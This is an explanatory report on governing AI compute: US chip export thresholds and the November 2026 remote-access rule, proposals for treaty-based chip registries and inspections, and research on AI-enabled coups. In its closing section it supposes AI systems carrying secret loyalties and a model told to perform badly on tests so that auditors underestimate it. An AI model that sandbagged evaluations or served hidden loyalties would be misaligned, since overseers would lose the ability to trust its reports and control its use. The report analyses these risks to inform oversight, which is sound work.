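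Exporters could send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. The limit covered all shipments to a recipient, so someone had to add up deliveries from different exporters. It reset each January, so a recipient could have received 3,400 chips within weeks by taking 1,700 in December and 1,700 the next month. A recipient that took the full allowance every year could have had 5,100 after three years.

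The chip makers' trade association, SIA (2025), objected to the whole approach, complaining that the rule imposed country quotas on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" and covered consumer products and older chips already in use worldwide. The complaint about cluster size has some merit. 500 sites of 100 chips would have used as much of a country's quota as one site of 50,000, although only the single site fits the national-security argument well.

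On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the bureau removed most of it and noted that the rule had "never been enforced". Nobody therefore knows whether the allocations would have exposed a company that was quietly gathering chips.

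### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 the press reported a draft that replaced country allocations with conditions that became stricter at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. Orders below 1,000 chips would reportedly have gone through a light review. Larger orders, up to and beyond 100,000, could have faced conditions such as security assurances or visits by American officials. At 200,000 the buyer's government would have had to make commitments to the United States, so the United States could also have used the licence to bargain with that government.

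The steps would have suited the concentration argument better than country quotas, because they applied to the size of a project. They were also much higher than the other limits. If the chips were H100s, the top step would have been about 3.2 billion TPP, four times the Diffusion Rule's allocation for a whole country. A limit stated as a number of chips has to name a reference chip, or it loosens with every new chip generation.

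The draft never became a rule. From May 2025, when the administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, until November 2026, the United States had no general limit on the total compute a foreign company could gather. Chinese companies were also using a much older gap in the export controls.

### Renting what one cannot buy

In 2009 the bureau advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the customer receives no chip or software. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia, the problem Egan and Heim had raised in 2023.

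Data-centre companies built capacity to meet this demand. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined lists of the top ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China. But there was little reason to smuggle them when customers in China could apparently use chips abroad remotely and legally.

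### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The bureau's interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule binds companies while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's term. The meaning is the same, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip such as the H100.

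An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies based in certain countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these are Macau and 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case, a milder policy than its presumption of refusal for most direct sales to Chinese companies. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already moved some chips to case-by-case review in January.

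Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a customer crosses the threshold with 759 of these chips. TechCrunch rounded this to about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a newer chip had three times the TPP, a customer would reach the threshold with about 250.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | Whose compute counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Rule, country allocation | 790 million | about 50,000 | Buyers in one country without special approval |
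| Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | One recipient |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million | about 758 | Companies based in listed countries, as users |

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold of 758 H100s "notably low", since the earlier yearly allowance was more than twice as large. The threshold is also less than a hundredth of the 100,000 H100s that would have triggered a cluster report under Executive Order 14110. Running at 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU sets its training threshold.

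The bureau has changed both the limit and what counts towards it. The Diffusion Rule counted chips that a company received or owned, while the new rule counts the computing power that a data centre makes available to restricted customers. Because TPP measures speed, the length of a rental doesn't affect the count. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold with 168,000 chip-hours of use, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it with more than six million.

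### Linked data centres

The rule also covers "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Data centers are linked if they are connected, digitally or otherwise, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator gives a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia, and runs the two sites as one system, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the licence requirement applies.

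Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the capacity that serves restricted customers separate from the rest. This might make the count easier and help an operator argue that its sites aren't linked.

The definition combines only sites that work together, which leaves a gap when a customer uses several unconnected suppliers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten independent operators would have 7,000 chips, or about 111 million TPP, but each operator would see only 11 million. If the company spread one training run across all ten, officials might argue that the sites had become linked, but no single operator would have the information to notice. Cloud reporting has the same structuring problem, but here the customer has a stronger motive to split its orders because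 it could lose the compute as well as its privacy.

### Whose use the operator must add together

The rule is less clear about customers than about buildings. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one data centre. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold, but each has only about 1.6 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that it is unclear under the rule whether the operator must add these amounts together.

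The bureau's wording leaves unclear whether an operator should count each company's computing power separately or add companies together. Its explanation of the new control refers to a significant volume of computing power provided "to or for an entity", which suggests a separate count for each company, but its summary of the same rule refers to "companies". Katten applies the threshold to a single company and advises operators to track the compute allocated to each "customer group" across linked sites. Morrison Foerster lists the counting method among the main issues on which industry should comment. The per-company reading seems to fit the rule's purpose slightly better, because ten unrelated start-ups are not one rival with a large pool of computing power. Still, an operator that wants to be safe will probably add all the companies together until the bureau clarifies the rule.

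The answer also affects how useful the rule is as an early warning. If operators count each corporate group separately, an application shows that one actor has reached a certain size, but if they combine all restricted customers, it may show only that many small Chinese businesses use the same data centre.

Corporate structure is easier to deal with because the rule covers any company whose ultimate parent is based in a listed country. A Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting compute through a subsidiary in Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the required customer checks also cover direct or indirect control, and interprets this as going beyond formal ownership. A company with a minority Chinese investor who appoints most of the board might therefore need a closer look.

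The bureau may also require a licence when a data centre serves a company outside the listed countries that is training models for a Chinese company, taking part in such training, or providing models to one. The last condition could cover ordinary businesses, such as a Singaporean developer that rents 2,000 H100s to run a chatbot and has one Chinese corporate customer. The data centre would need to know about that customer and work out how much of the developer's capacity to count as provided "for" it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to get such information about their customers' customers.

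### When a data centre withholds information

A licence requirement that depends on what exporters know would normally give them a reason not to ask questions. To prevent this, the bureau requires exporters to obtain enough information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, officials treat the gap as a warning sign. They presume that the exporter knew of the prohibited use unless it resolves the warning sign before shipping.

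This gives the seller a reason to demand records that the US government would have trouble getting from a foreign company itself. Nvidia, for example, can decline to supply a data centre that won't describe its customers. The seller has the most leverage before delivery. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to comply, though it may need the same supplier for the next generation of chips.

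The duty therefore continues after delivery. The bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips installed long ago can therefore become subject to the requirement. Suppose an operator has 5,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. If the customer asks for another 200, the operator needs a licence before it agrees, even though it is not shipping any chips.

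Exporters who send chips without a licence must explain the threshold to the recipient in writing. They must also keep a record of the notice, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A foreign operator would then find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the threshold.

### Exceptions that produce reports

Much of the world's AI hardware ranks products, posts and videos, and the bureau doesn't regard that work as the same kind of threat. The rule therefore exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to suggest things to customers. The exemption doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, software or other new content.

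Companies that use the exemption must tell the bureau the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP it receives and the checks they carried out. These reports matter because they would show officials where large clusters are, even while the owners use them harmlessly. A cluster that recommends videos can soon train a language model instead, often on the same chips. Katten warns, however, that part of the bureau's explanation seems to say that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days, so companies should confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

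A separate part of the rule requires other reports. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. They don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, but they must then report the shipments every month and identify the parties and their ultimate parents. Officials could add up the shipments by parent company to follow the growth of, say, an American cloud provider's capacity in Malaysia, though the reports cover some of the companies the bureau is least worried about.

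### The 90-day transition and the dispute about the past

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Filing an application by then is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that this provision doesn't define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the same 12 million TPP. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

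Operators who comply during the transition will have to reveal large existing arrangements with Chinese companies, some of them years old, within three months. But they also have a reason to stay quiet, because applying for a licence now may give officials evidence of an earlier violation that they didn't know they had committed. The bureau claims that a rule from October 2023 already required a licence when a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past arrangements "contestable".

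The older test depends on a company's share of a data centre's chips, not on how many it uses. A Chinese company that uses 60 of the 100 chips in a small data centre is its main user, but one that uses 4,000 of 10,000 is not. The new threshold covers the second company, so it fits the concentration argument much better.

It is also uncertain whether the bureau has the legal authority to do all this. WilmerHale notes that Congress never passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the bureau supported that would have extended its authority to remote use. If a court ruled that renting out computing power is a service outside the bureau's authority, the controls on shipping chips would probably survive, but the duty on foreign operators whose customers change later would be less likely to.

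### How much warning a licence gives

The warning can come early for new data centres. If an operator plans to buy 10,000 H100s for a Chinese tenant, the exporter has to apply for a licence before shipping them, and the tenant can't start training until they arrive. Officials learn the quantity, location and customer while they can still refuse. They get less warning when an operator moves existing chips from one customer to another, because the new customer could start work almost immediately if the operator ignored the rule.

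A licence requirement also changes the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. Companies have more reason to avoid applying for a licence than sending a notice, because they could lose the compute and not just some privacy. Many customers will therefore stop at 700 H100s or look for another supplier, and officials won't hear from them. If no one applies, Chinese companies may have given up renting large clusters abroad, or they may have learned to divide their orders.

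If operators had to report customers approaching the licence threshold, officials could see a company collecting 600 chips from each of several suppliers. Egan and Heim's scheme alerts cloud providers at 50% and 80% of its limit. The same fractions of 12 million TPP would be about 380 and 610 H100s. Operators would have to report customers at those levels but wouldn't need permission to serve them. This would produce many more reports, since a few hundred H100s is a modest amount for an AI business.

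The rule also misses much of the compute a rival may hold. It counts only chips under US jurisdiction, so a Chinese company's licence application does not show how many Huawei chips it uses at home. A company with no links to a listed country can also gather compute in most of the world without triggering the data-centre threshold. For example, a private group could rent 100,000 H100s in Norway, and the size of the cluster would not create a licence requirement. The abandoned Diffusion Rule at least covered more of the relevant actors if the concern is dangerous accumulation by anyone, not just by China.

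### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Countries that host data centres can collect information that American officials lack. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The brief press report describes a plan and gives no threshold.

Import records and power use would be more useful together. The records show how many chips a data centre has received, and its power use gives a rough idea of how many are running. At about 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a site that has imported 10,000 should draw around 10 megawatts when busy. If it draws only three, many of the chips may be idle, not yet installed, or no longer there. If it draws far more than its imports explain, it may have undeclared chips.

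Disclosure would apply to every data centre in Malaysia, whatever the nationality of its customers, and operators would have less reason to evade it than a licence requirement. But the two figures the minister mentioned wouldn't identify who is renting the chips. If a site in Johor reported 20,000 H100s running at full power, the government would still have to ask the operator whether they were serving one customer or two hundred.

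## Treaty proposals to monitor every large holding of chips

No government can count every large holding of chips by itself. US export controls don't cover Chinese-made chips, and Chinese officials can't check what an American company does with its chips at home. Some researchers want a treaty under which every country would declare its large holdings and let others check them. The United States and China would have to accept these checks too, since they are the most able to build a dangerous system in secret.

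### Why inspectors need a complete list

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) concludes that inspectors must know about all of a company's chips before they can trust its account of what the chips did. Suppose a company declares three training runs, all within the rules, and inspectors confirm that its declared chips did exactly that work. They still can't tell whether the company did a fourth run on chips it never declared.

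Shavit proposes a directory that links each AI chip's serial number to its owner. An international consortium would start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023. Monitors would count the chips there and follow them through packaging to the first buyer. If a batch went missing, the last holder would have to account for it. Owners would report every later resale or loss. The directory would list Microsoft as the owner of many of the chips that OpenAI uses, so if governments wanted to know who was gathering compute, it would also have to record large rentals.

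Inspectors would use the directory to choose chips at random. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the owner would keep records that explain every fingerprint. A large run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations spread over a year takes about 314 H100s at full speed. If the owner has 1,000 chips and each saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, a randomly chosen chip has about a 30% chance of holding evidence. The chance of missing the run is then:

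chance of missing the run = 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number of chips inspected

Seven inspections a year would have a more than 90% chance of catching the run. But if the owner had kept those 314 chips out of the directory, inspecting the other chips would never reveal the run.

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors the whole world would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to catch runs of 10²⁵ operations. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that is 232 people, compared with 280 inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. The number depends on the world's total computing power, which is equivalent to 30 million H100s under Shavit's assumptions. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was about 16 million, which would require about 125 inspectors. Catching runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's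 model of 2020, would take about 30 times as many inspectors.

These inspectors would catch a training run within 30 days of its end, which is late for a warning. They could catch it midway by looking for smaller runs, but would have to check more chips. The directory could give earlier notice, because a company's entry would grow as it bought chips, before it trained anything.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

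*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers published in November 2025, has the lowest threshold of the proposals here, at 16 H100s. The researchers want to ban the building of AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, because they expect it would lead to human extinction. They would monitor chips mainly to enforce that ban, so their scheme is much stricter than one meant only to give warning.

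The draft divides training runs into bands by compute. Developers could do runs of up to 10²² operations without telling anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code, data and a compute estimate in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. It caps further training of models that predate the treaty at 10²³, because many of them have already used more than 10²⁴ and anyone can download some of them.

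Countries would have to keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored building. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or have connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second in total. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building exactly meet the limit, and a third would exceed it. In the units of US export rules, the limit is about 253,000 TPP, roughly a fiftieth of the 12 million in the November 2026 remote-access rule.

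Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type, number and connections of the chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and the largest data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters would move into shared facilities. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

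A new Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers and coordinate the inspectors, cameras and sensors at declared sites. It would answer to an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments, which would also continue their own intelligence work. If there were credible evidence of a hidden site, the council could call a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours. A country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

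The council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness because the drafters expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government would then have to rely on its own intelligence.

### Why the limits are so low

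The ban on training starts at 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which the revoked US order required reports, and about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. MIRI's drafters argue that nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, though they don't claim that models of this size are dangerous now. They also want a margin for better algorithms.

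The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. People with unmonitored chips could therefore do the small runs the treaty allows, but banned runs would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. The drafters think it might eventually have to fall to eight chips, although they already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

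By Shavit's arithmetic, inspectors would have to check ten times as many chips to catch training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP as to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty would avoid relying on random checks by concentrating chips in fewer buildings and monitoring them continuously.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Some people think searching for existing chips is pointless because new production will soon dwarf them. Shavit partly agrees. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, but Shavit expects them to matter less as newer chips improve. MIRI's drafters reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000, assembled in one place, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

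The drafters have the stronger case if the limit is 10²⁴, because old chips will always be able to do a run of that size. Shavit's view is more reasonable if governments care only about frontier runs and the frontier keeps moving up.

To find hidden chips, officials would start with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server companies such as Dell. They would compare these with the registers to look for buyers who had declared too few chips. They would also interview people who build and cool data centres, and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Police could run sting operations against smugglers.

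Large sites are also visible from outside. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. Its transmission lines show up even in public satellite images, and its waste heat in infrared. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar power connections, so inspectors might visit those to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

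The drafters give rough judgments of how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The table's power figures cover only the chips, and its times are for chips running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find | Target for registering them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
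| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

The largest clusters could break the training limit before an inspector arrived. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do so in 28 hours, and even after the council had agreed on an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. This is the best argument for counting chip holdings as well as training runs, since officials would have to find such a cluster before its owner used it.

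Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the hardest case for monitoring. They would cost roughly $31 million at the drafters' prices, use less than a megawatt, and reach the banned level in 12 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than three years, so they would be much less worrying under a treaty with a limit that high. Such a treaty could concentrate on the sites that are easiest to find.

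The difficulty ratings are the drafters' own judgments and haven't been tested against a government trying to hide chips. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. Public evidence is less encouraging, since Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of frontier AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that no published study measures how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training. Inspectors can use an unusual power reading to decide where to go, but they would still have to look inside.

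The draft's legal text allows 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster, but its search plan schedules two years for finding the smallest ones. Many countries would probably miss the legal deadline even if they cooperated, and other governments would struggle to tell a slow search from a dishonest one.

### The "Pause Button" report

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, June 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to halt large training runs. Most of its mechanisms, including a worldwide chip registry, customer checks and limits on chip production, come from earlier MIRI research. The report gives two example thresholds from existing proposals, 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run.

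The cluster threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110. It equals about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. A cluster just under the threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would reach the training limit of 10²⁵ operations in about three days. MIRI's two limits are much more consistent with each other, because the largest unmonitored cluster would need two years to do a banned run.

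Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely more on the chips to prevent this. They suggest tamper-proof caps that stop a chip after a set number of operations, licences that a chip needs in order to run, and hardware that limits how many chips can work together. If these measures worked, inspectors would have less need to find a cluster in time.

They also have a more developed plan for revising thresholds. An expert panel would meet regularly and lower the limit when a new model matched the best earlier ones with less compute. They would use broad tests of models' abilities to keep the compute threshold up to date, but not to trigger the pause directly, because such tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

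### Which monitoring hardware is ready

In a survey published in April 2026, Ansari rates the maturity of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware. The scale runs from methods governments could deploy now, to those that need only engineering work, to those that still need research, to speculative ideas. Ansari finds that the methods most needed for treaties are the least mature.

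Cloud billing records are ready to use, although they don't cover chips that a company runs for itself. Power meters are ready to use for finding large sites, but identifying AI training from power use needs more work. Software that recognises training is ready only where nobody is trying to fool it. Ansari puts identity checks on cloud customers one step further from use, because providers would have to coordinate to catch customers who split their orders to avoid detection.

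Counters that could prove how much work a chip has done still need research. An H100 counts its operations, but those counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. One proposed replacement would add thousands of small security circuits to each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. MIRI's drafters think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

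Ansari warns that chipmaking may spread to more companies and countries during those years, which could make it harder to require everyone to use the hardware once it is ready. But an accumulation threshold doesn't depend on these counters, because inspectors can already count the chips in a declared building. The missing technology is mainly for checking what the chips are doing.

Until it exists, MIRI's drafters would rely on people at the sites and some simple restrictions. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so inspectors could hinder training by allowing only slow cables. They would switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify.

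### How far the nuclear parallel goes

Nuclear safeguards depend on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that someone might need to make a bomb, and on the time within which inspectors should detect that this much is missing. Monitoring proposals for AI use similar numbers. MIRI's proposal in effect sets the significant quantity at 16 H100s. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would aim to detect a training run of a certain size within 30 days of its end.

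Monitoring chips resembles monitoring nuclear material in several respects. Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can make uranium for power stations or weapons, just as the same chips can train a harmless or a harmful model, so inspectors of both must check how people use the equipment. Both industries also have narrow supply chains. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its experience suggests that inspectors can work in sensitive places for years without learning all their secrets. Intelligence from member countries also helped expose undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea, and MIRI's drafters expect to depend on similar tips.

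Another lesson Ansari draws from the IAEA is that monitoring equipment only has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors will find, not make tampering impossible. That standard is much easier for chip designers to meet, but it helps only if inspectors visit before the owner has finished a dangerous run.

The parallel with nuclear safeguards is weakest on the two numbers, the quantity needed and the detection time. Physics largely determines how much material a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system changes as chips and algorithms improve. The time inspectors have to detect a diversion also depends on how many chips are missing. Under MIRI's assumptions, about 130 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in the 90 days between updates of the register, and 1,000 could do so in 12 days. Paper declarations would be too slow to catch any large diversion in time,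 so inspectors would need continuous monitoring.

Mistakes would also be harder to reverse. Shavit notes that once a developer has trained a model, people can copy it without leaving a trace and run it on consumer hardware. The nuclear treaty has survived several failures. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. MIRI's drafters think that even one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal, so their system would have to work better than the nuclear one it is based on.

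The nuclear treaty also mainly inspects countries that don't have nuclear weapons. A chip treaty would have to inspect the two leading AI powers, which makes it more like the American and Soviet missile treaties. Under those treaties, each side inspected the other's large missiles and the plants that made them. These were mostly under government control, whereas AI data centres belong largely to private companies with millions of customers.

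### Intrusiveness and consent

Under MIRI's draft, an American company would need a Chinese official's signature to train a model with a tenth of the compute used for GPT-3. That official could also ask to see the code and data. The draft would let inspectors view sensitive material only under supervision and forbid them to remove data or storage devices. Shavit's scheme would reveal less. The company would give inspectors coded summaries of its training records, and both sides would check the originals on an isolated computer cluster that they trust. Owners who didn't want inspectors in their buildings could send selected chips to a neutral site. But Shavit acknowledges that researchers haven't yet found a reliable way to prove that training records are genuine.

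Shavit also warns that very strict verification can make countries less willing to comply, and that companies will accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase. The warning applies especially to MIRI's draft, which restricts some research as well as chips.

Critics also worry that governments could use registers, inspections and the tracking of researchers to control their own citizens. The drafters acknowledge this risk and propose narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely soon, but anyone who doubts it will see immediate harms from surveillance and only a speculative benefit.

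The drafters concede that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to such a treaty. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. The 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but their support doesn't show that either government would let the other inspect its data centres.

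The drafters think most other countries would follow once the two powers had agreed, because members could buy AI chips and non-members generally couldn't. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A member might still build up its hardware legally and then leave. The drafters would limit chip production if necessary, and rely on the remaining members to act before the departing country could finish a dangerous system.

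They also suggest a much smaller first step. The United States and China could exchange confidential reports each year on the location and capacity of the data centres behind their most important AI systems, and notify each other before very large training runs. Neither would have to stop training or admit inspectors at first. Each would learn something about the other's build-up, but could check whether the reports were complete only through its own intelligence gathering.

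## Exclusive access to the strongest models

The thresholds described so far are meant to detect an actor that is gathering chips. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power over a country. They might do it without buying or renting more chips, because an AI company already has chips and a president might be able to take control of them by law. A register of chip owners would then show nothing unusual, but outsiders could look instead for exclusive access to the strongest AI systems.

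### From exclusive access to a seizure of power

Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research institute, worry about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning strategy and persuading people. They acknowledge that such systems would be far more capable than those of 2025, and that people disagree about when or whether they will arrive. The danger arises if only one group has them, because if many rival groups did, each could use its own to resist the others.

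Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. First, the number of leading AI companies may fall, because each new model costs more to train and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the rest. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. Second, fewer people within each company may be able to use the best model. Managers will probably withhold dangerous abilities from the public and most staff, and will need fewer researchers once AI does the research. Senior executives could still demand unrestricted use for themselves, and officials could demand it too, citing national security.

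A group with exclusive access to the strongest models could try to take power in several ways. It could hack into a military's autonomous weapons, disable some and take over the rest. It could design its own weapons and build them in automated factories, with no workers who might report what they were making. A president could also use the models for a more familiar kind of power grab, to find legal loopholes, target propaganda and outmanoeuvre opponents. All of these are easier if the other side has no comparable models to defend itself with.

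The group might not need much force. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. A tenth of an army can therefore win if it convinces the rest that the outcome is already settled. A group that could break into military communications would be well placed to do that.

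Davidson also gives reasons to doubt that a company could do this. A company has exclusive access to its own models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in their development to get it. But the company would have more trouble turning that access into armed force. It might have to build a secret loyalty into systems it supplied to the military, and a tester could discover that loyalty years later. A modern military would also use hundreds of AI systems, and its contractors might notice flaws in the systems' designs. A president, by contrast, could act openly and claim legal authority for each step.

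This difference affects where a warning could come from. A president's takeover of the leading AI companies would be public, though people might disagree about the motive. If a chief executive began using a company's best model to gain power, the only evidence might be in the company's internal records.

The argument is a series of forecasts, and Forethought illustrates it with invented scenarios because nobody has yet staged such a coup. The later steps depend on AI systems and automated armies that don't exist. The first step is easier to check because it depends only on whether a company has kept its strongest model to a small group.

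### What outsiders would need to know

Forethought wants AI companies to disclose what their best models can do, including models that only their own staff use. It noted in April 2025 that no rule required companies to publish this for internal models. It also wants them to disclose who uses their systems, for what purpose and with how much compute, especially for military work and AI research. The public would get an edited version. The full version would go to a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from every major party, and independent auditors.

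This proposal differs from the reporting rules described earlier in the breadth of that list. Under Executive Order 14110, companies would have reported to the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. That works if the threat is a company or a foreign state, but not if the president plans to misuse AI, because the warning would have gone to the president's own administration.

Companies would also log how their own staff use the models, and review the logs together with information about each person's job. One session rarely reveals much, because lobbying is legal and someone looking for software flaws may want to fix them or exploit them. A reviewer who sees months of sessions has a better chance of telling the difference. Logs are much less useful if a plotter needs only one answer from the model, because the reviewer would read it too late.

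Senior executives could switch off the logging of model use, or ask for a version of the model that bypasses it. Forethought therefore argues that a company's security has to hold against its own leaders. The company could offer its least restricted models only through an interface that records every request, or require several people to approve their use. It could also require more people to approve work that needs a lot of compute, and ensure that no small group has better models or more compute than everyone else.

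Sharing the model deals with the problem most directly, since a group loses its exclusive access once others can use the same thing. It also creates new risks, because each new user might misuse the model or let someone steal it. Forethought therefore recommends a different level of sharing for each ability:

- almost everyone should have help with strategy and general intellectual work;
- people who protect critical systems should get hacking abilities first, with several parties watching how they use them;
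- employees and auditors should share the ability to do AI research, so that they can check for hidden loyalties;
- few people should have military research abilities, and several government bodies should oversee them.

All of this relies on outsiders knowing how good the best model is. If its developers had made it secretly loyal to them, they could tell it to do badly on tests. Auditors would then see only a small gap between that model and its competitors, when the real gap was large.

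### Measuring access

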